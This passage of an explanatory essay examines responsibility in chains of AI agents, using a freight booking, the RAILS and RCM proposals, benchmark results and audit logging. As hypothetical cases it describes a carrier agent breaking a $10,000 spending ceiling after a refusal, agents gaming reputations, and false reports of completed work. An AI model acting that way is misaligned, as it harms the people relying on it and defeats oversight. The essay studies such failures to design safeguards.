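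Regimentation, such as a spending limit, might make all this unnecessary, but it works only for what the orchestrator controls. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that a delegator pass on only the permissions that a subtask requires. If the orchestrator controlled the payment account, it could authorise payments of at most $10,000, and the carrier's booking would fail. The limit would not stop a carrier that pays from its own account and bills later.

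### Grading the choice of delegatee

In the *RAILS* proposal, every handover creates a new contract. The two agents sign a record of the task, its limits and the evidence that will count as proof. Each contract gets its own verdict, and each agent has a "passport" that collects its verdicts. A delegator's passport reflects its own work as well as whom it hired, on what terms, and what standard of evidence it required.

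If all three agents knew about the ceiling, the carrier's passport would show that it broke the limit, and the broker's would show a bad choice of carrier. If the broker forgot to mention the ceiling, the carrier's passport would show a success, and the broker's would show poor terms. These entries reflect what each agent did more accurately than a rule that blames only one of them.

Grading a choice fairly is harder than grading a result. If the carrier had respected its limits in a thousand earlier bookings, the broker chose well and had bad luck. Another broker might hire an untested carrier, get a cheap slot, and look like a good judge of carriers. A fair grade would depend on what the broker could have known at the time.

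Agents can also manipulate their records. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can build a reputation by accepting only easy jobs, and that one operator can create many agents that appear unrelated.

A mark on a passport does not repay the shipper either. Each verdict in *RAILS* includes a finding of fault and an estimate of the loss, but de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan leave assigning fault along a chain to future work, and their experiments do not cover chains. Their company, Evolutionairy AI, is building a product from the proposal.

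### Duties on both sides of a commitment

The responsibility-centred coordination mechanism (RCM) of Nguyen and colleagues builds the rule that delegators keep their responsibility into a working system. It gives duties to the creditor as well as the debtor. Each commitment is a record with three parts:

C = ⟨d, s, ρ⟩

Here d describes the job, s is its current state, and ρ lists each party's duties in that state. The description names the delegator, the delegatee and the outcome they want. It also sets out when work may begin, what counts as completion, what the delegatee may do, the budget and the deadline. The shipper's ceiling would be part of the budget.

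| State | What has happened | Delegator's duties | Delegatee's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The delegator has proposed the job | Manage the request | None |
| Agreed | The delegatee has accepted | Monitor the job and step in if the outcome is at risk | Report important changes |
| Detached | The condition for starting holds | The same | Do the work and report important changes |
| Executing | The delegatee has started work | The same | The same |
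| Discharged | The delegator has verified the result | None | None |
| Violated | The delegator has confirmed a missed outcome or a broken limit | Close the commitment and consider a replacement | None once it is closed |
| Cancelled | The delegator has ended the job early | None | None |
| Released | The delegator has freed the delegatee without recording a violation | None | None |
| Expired | The deadline has passed with the job unresolved | None | None |

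Some of these states have different meanings from Singh's. In his account the debtor cancels a commitment, while in RCM the delegator does. For Singh, delivering the result is enough to discharge a commitment, but RCM also requires the delegator to verify it. This protects delegators against false reports of finished work. However, it also lets them decide whether their own claims have been met, and a delegatee that has done the work perfectly can remain bound if the delegator never checks it.

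Suppose the carrier finds no slot under $10,000 and has not yet booked anything. Recovery in RCM would go like this:

1. The carrier reports the problem to the broker.
2. The broker closes their commitment, either by releasing the carrier or by recording a violation if the carrier has missed its deadline.
3. The broker looks for another carrier. In the experiments, an agent could contact at most two candidates per attempt.
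4. The broker tells the orchestrator about any change that affects the booking.

Throughout, the broker still owes the orchestrator a slot, and the orchestrator still owes the shipper one. If the carrier has already agreed to pay $13,000, these steps can find a new carrier but cannot get the money back. But RCM checks each action against the agent's duties and the agreed terms before the agent takes it, so a check that compared the fee with the budget could block the booking.

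### How well RCM performed

Nguyen and colleagues compared RCM with ten other ways of coordinating agents. Some give agents fixed roles, some have them debate, and others search automatically for a good workflow. Each team had sixteen agents, all running on either GPT-5.4 or Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

The benchmarks AIME25 (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming) do not require agents to cooperate. In Claw-Eval and Claw-Eval-Live, the agents needed one another's tools. Claw-Eval has 300 tasks, such as coordinating several office services, and includes deliberate failures. Claw-Eval-Live has 105 tasks based on current business workflows.

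| Benchmark | Model | RCM | Best rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 44.3 | +18.7 |
| Claw-Eval | GPT-5.4 | 72.8 | 66.5 | +6.3 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | Qwen3-4B | 61.4 | 59.5 | +1.9 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | GPT-5.4 | 79.4 | 71.9 | +7.5 |
| AIME25 | Qwen3-4B | 50.0 | 36.7 | +13.3 |
| AIME25 | GPT-5.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 |
| HumanEval | GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 98.5 | −1.5 |

The 18.7-point gain is the largest in the table and comes from the weaker model. The 1.9-point gain is about as large as the variation between runs. With GPT-5.4, RCM helps on the tasks that require cooperation and makes little difference on the others.

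The researchers also removed parts of RCM one at a time and repeated Claw-Eval with GPT-5.4:

| Version | Task score | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Full RCM | 72.8 | 82.8 |
| Only the most relevant agent receives the initial task | 61.5 | 73.9 |
| No explicit duties for the delegator | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| No explicit duties for the delegatee | 50.4 | 65.0 |
| No commitment states | 56.6 | 47.8 |
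| No links between a commitment and those that support it | 60.8 | 68.9 |
| No message protocol | 46.7 | 69.3 |

Removing the delegator's duties lowered task performance by 12.4 points, which is good evidence that delegators should keep watching the work they hand on. But giving the initial task to one well-chosen agent, instead of all sixteen, lowered it almost as much, so part of RCM's advantage may come from how it starts a task and have little to do with responsibility. The message protocol, which standardises how agents propose, accept, report and verify work, mattered most for task performance.

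### Whether the score measures responsibility

RCM's responsibility score was 82.8, compared with 72.6 for AgentVerse, the best rival. The table shows the four percentages that it averages:

| Measure | RCM | AgentVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that an agent reported | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Failures after which an agent changed course | 99.0 | 95.7 |
| Changes of course that worked | 67.0 | 40.6 |
| Task completion | 65.4 | 58.4 |

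Both teams nearly always noticed failures, but RCM was much better at fixing them. Fixing failures, the third measure, accounts for 6.6 points of the 10.2-point difference between the teams.

Fixing failures is valuable, but an agent can do it irresponsibly. Suppose the port's booking system rejects an offer of $10,000. The study counts this as a failure because a tool has returned an explicit refusal. The carrier reports the refusal, raises its offer to $13,000 and gets the slot, so it scores perfectly on the first three measures. The overcharge counts as a failure only if the booking system flags it. Task completion might reflect it, but only if the marking scheme includes the ceiling. Claw-Eval has a separate safety score, which affects the task score but is not part of the responsibility score.

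The score also covers the team as a whole and does not check whether the agent that reported a failure was the one that owed the report, or whether the right delegator received it. It counts only the failures each team encountered, so teams that avoid easy mistakes may face a harder test. Nguyen and colleagues report that teams with higher responsibility scores also did better at the tasks, but the two measures overlap. "Failure handling" would be a more accurate name for the score than "responsibility".

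RCM's monitoring method was also tested on Who&When, a benchmark that comes closer to backward-looking responsibility. A system must study a failed run and identify the agent at fault and the decisive mistake. Its F1 score is 100 if it finds every culprit and accuses nobody else. With GPT-5.4, the method scored 66.3 for the agent, 23.9 for the mistake and 14.7 for getting both right. Its average of 35.0 was well above the 25.1 of the best rival, OpenAI's o3. With Qwen3-4B the method averaged 24.3, so GPT-5.4's greater ability may explain much of the improvement.

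### Records that lead back up the chain

If delegators keep their responsibility, the shipper needs only its agreement with the orchestrator and the final bill to show that the orchestrator broke its commitment. The orchestrator can then use its agreement with the broker in the same way, and so on down the chain. If the rule instead sent the shipper straight to the carrier, the shipper would need evidence about the whole chain.

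Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that no agent system can be accountable unless an auditor can establish five things:

| What the auditor must establish | What this requires in the freight case |
|---|---|
| What happened | The booking request, including the fee |
| In what context | Earlier offers, refusals, retries and approvals |
| Whether it broke a rule | The fee and the ceiling that applied to it |
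| Who was responsible | The handovers from orchestrator to broker to carrier |
| Whether the evidence is trustworthy | Protection against later changes to the log |

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on information that none of the relevant log entries contains, nobody can tell from the log whether an agent broke the rule. For example, if the carrier's log contains the fee but not the ceiling, adding more entries about fees will not help.

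Their claim that accountability requires these records only partly conflicts with Chopra and Singh's view that traceability is not necessary for accountability. The shipper can demand an explanation from the orchestrator without knowing that the carrier exists, but finding out which agent caused the overcharge requires records that extend past the orchestrator.

Some of the technology already exists. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against rules and keeps signed records. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, adding a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But its records identify the session and the agent that made the call, not the full chain of delegation. In the freight case, they would identify the carrier even if the broker had failed to mention the ceiling. People who rely on such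 incomplete records may therefore blame whoever acted last.

Investigators can sometimes recover part of a missing audit trail. One method hides a statistical pattern in the text each agent writes, so an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of text units correctly. It recovers the order of the passages in the final output but doesn't show who gave instructions to whom, so it could not replace a record of the handovers.

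The kind of evidence matters as well as the amount. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan rank evidence from weakest to strongest as an agent's unsupported word, signed statements, outside receipts, and mathematical proof. A signature proves who made a statement but not that it is true, so the broker's signed report on the carrier is only as reliable as the broker's checks.

They tested this ranking by having nine language models judge whether software agents had completed their work in 180 artificial cases. When the agent's own report was the only evidence, individual models approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. The four models that approved none of it also rejected at least half of the sound work. When the models instead saw a reliable log that listed the failed tests, all nine caught every defect.

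Under the *RAILS* rule, a judge's verdict does not count if it relies on evidence below an agreed standard. With this rule in place, the rate of wrong approvals fell to zero for every model. This follows almost directly from the rule, which excludes the self-reports that had misled the models. However, a strict standard also holds up honest agents that have no stronger evidence. In a simulation, 40.7% of jobs went through when the researchers relaxed the standard for small jobs, compared with none under the strict standard.

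### Where the chain ends in law

The orchestrator, the broker and the carrier are programs, so penalties have little effect on them. If the carrier agent gets a bad record, its operator can retire it and register another. A claim for $3,000 is useful to the shipper only if it reaches someone who can pay. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that RCM does not replace human accountability. Milosevic and Rabhi require that the actions of a group of agents be traceable to the parties ultimately responsible, even when no human takes part in the work.

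Burgess likewise holds an agent's owner ultimately responsible for it, but he doubts that responsibility can always be traced to a particular person. An agent may combine parts from several companies, and the combination can change with every request, so a chain of responsibility may have "no unique and logical end". He suggests that people may come to treat AI agents first as objects, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals.

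Commitments avoid part of this difficulty. Once we know on whose behalf the orchestrator made its promise, we know who owes the shipper an explanation, even if we can't tell whose intentions produced the $13,000 booking. The difficulty remains for anyone who was promised nothing, such as a hospital whose urgent shipment the carrier's booking displaced.

Contracts can also limit who is liable along the chain. Burgess notes that people usually accept software tools at their own risk, often without much thought. If the broker's terms of service exclude liability for overcharges, the orchestrator's operator may have no claim against the broker, but it must still answer to the shipper. *RAILS* would give both sides signed records for such a dispute, but it leaves courts to decide how much weight the records carry, and the law differs from country to country. A company that lets its agent hire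 other agents should therefore read their terms before its own agent promises a price.
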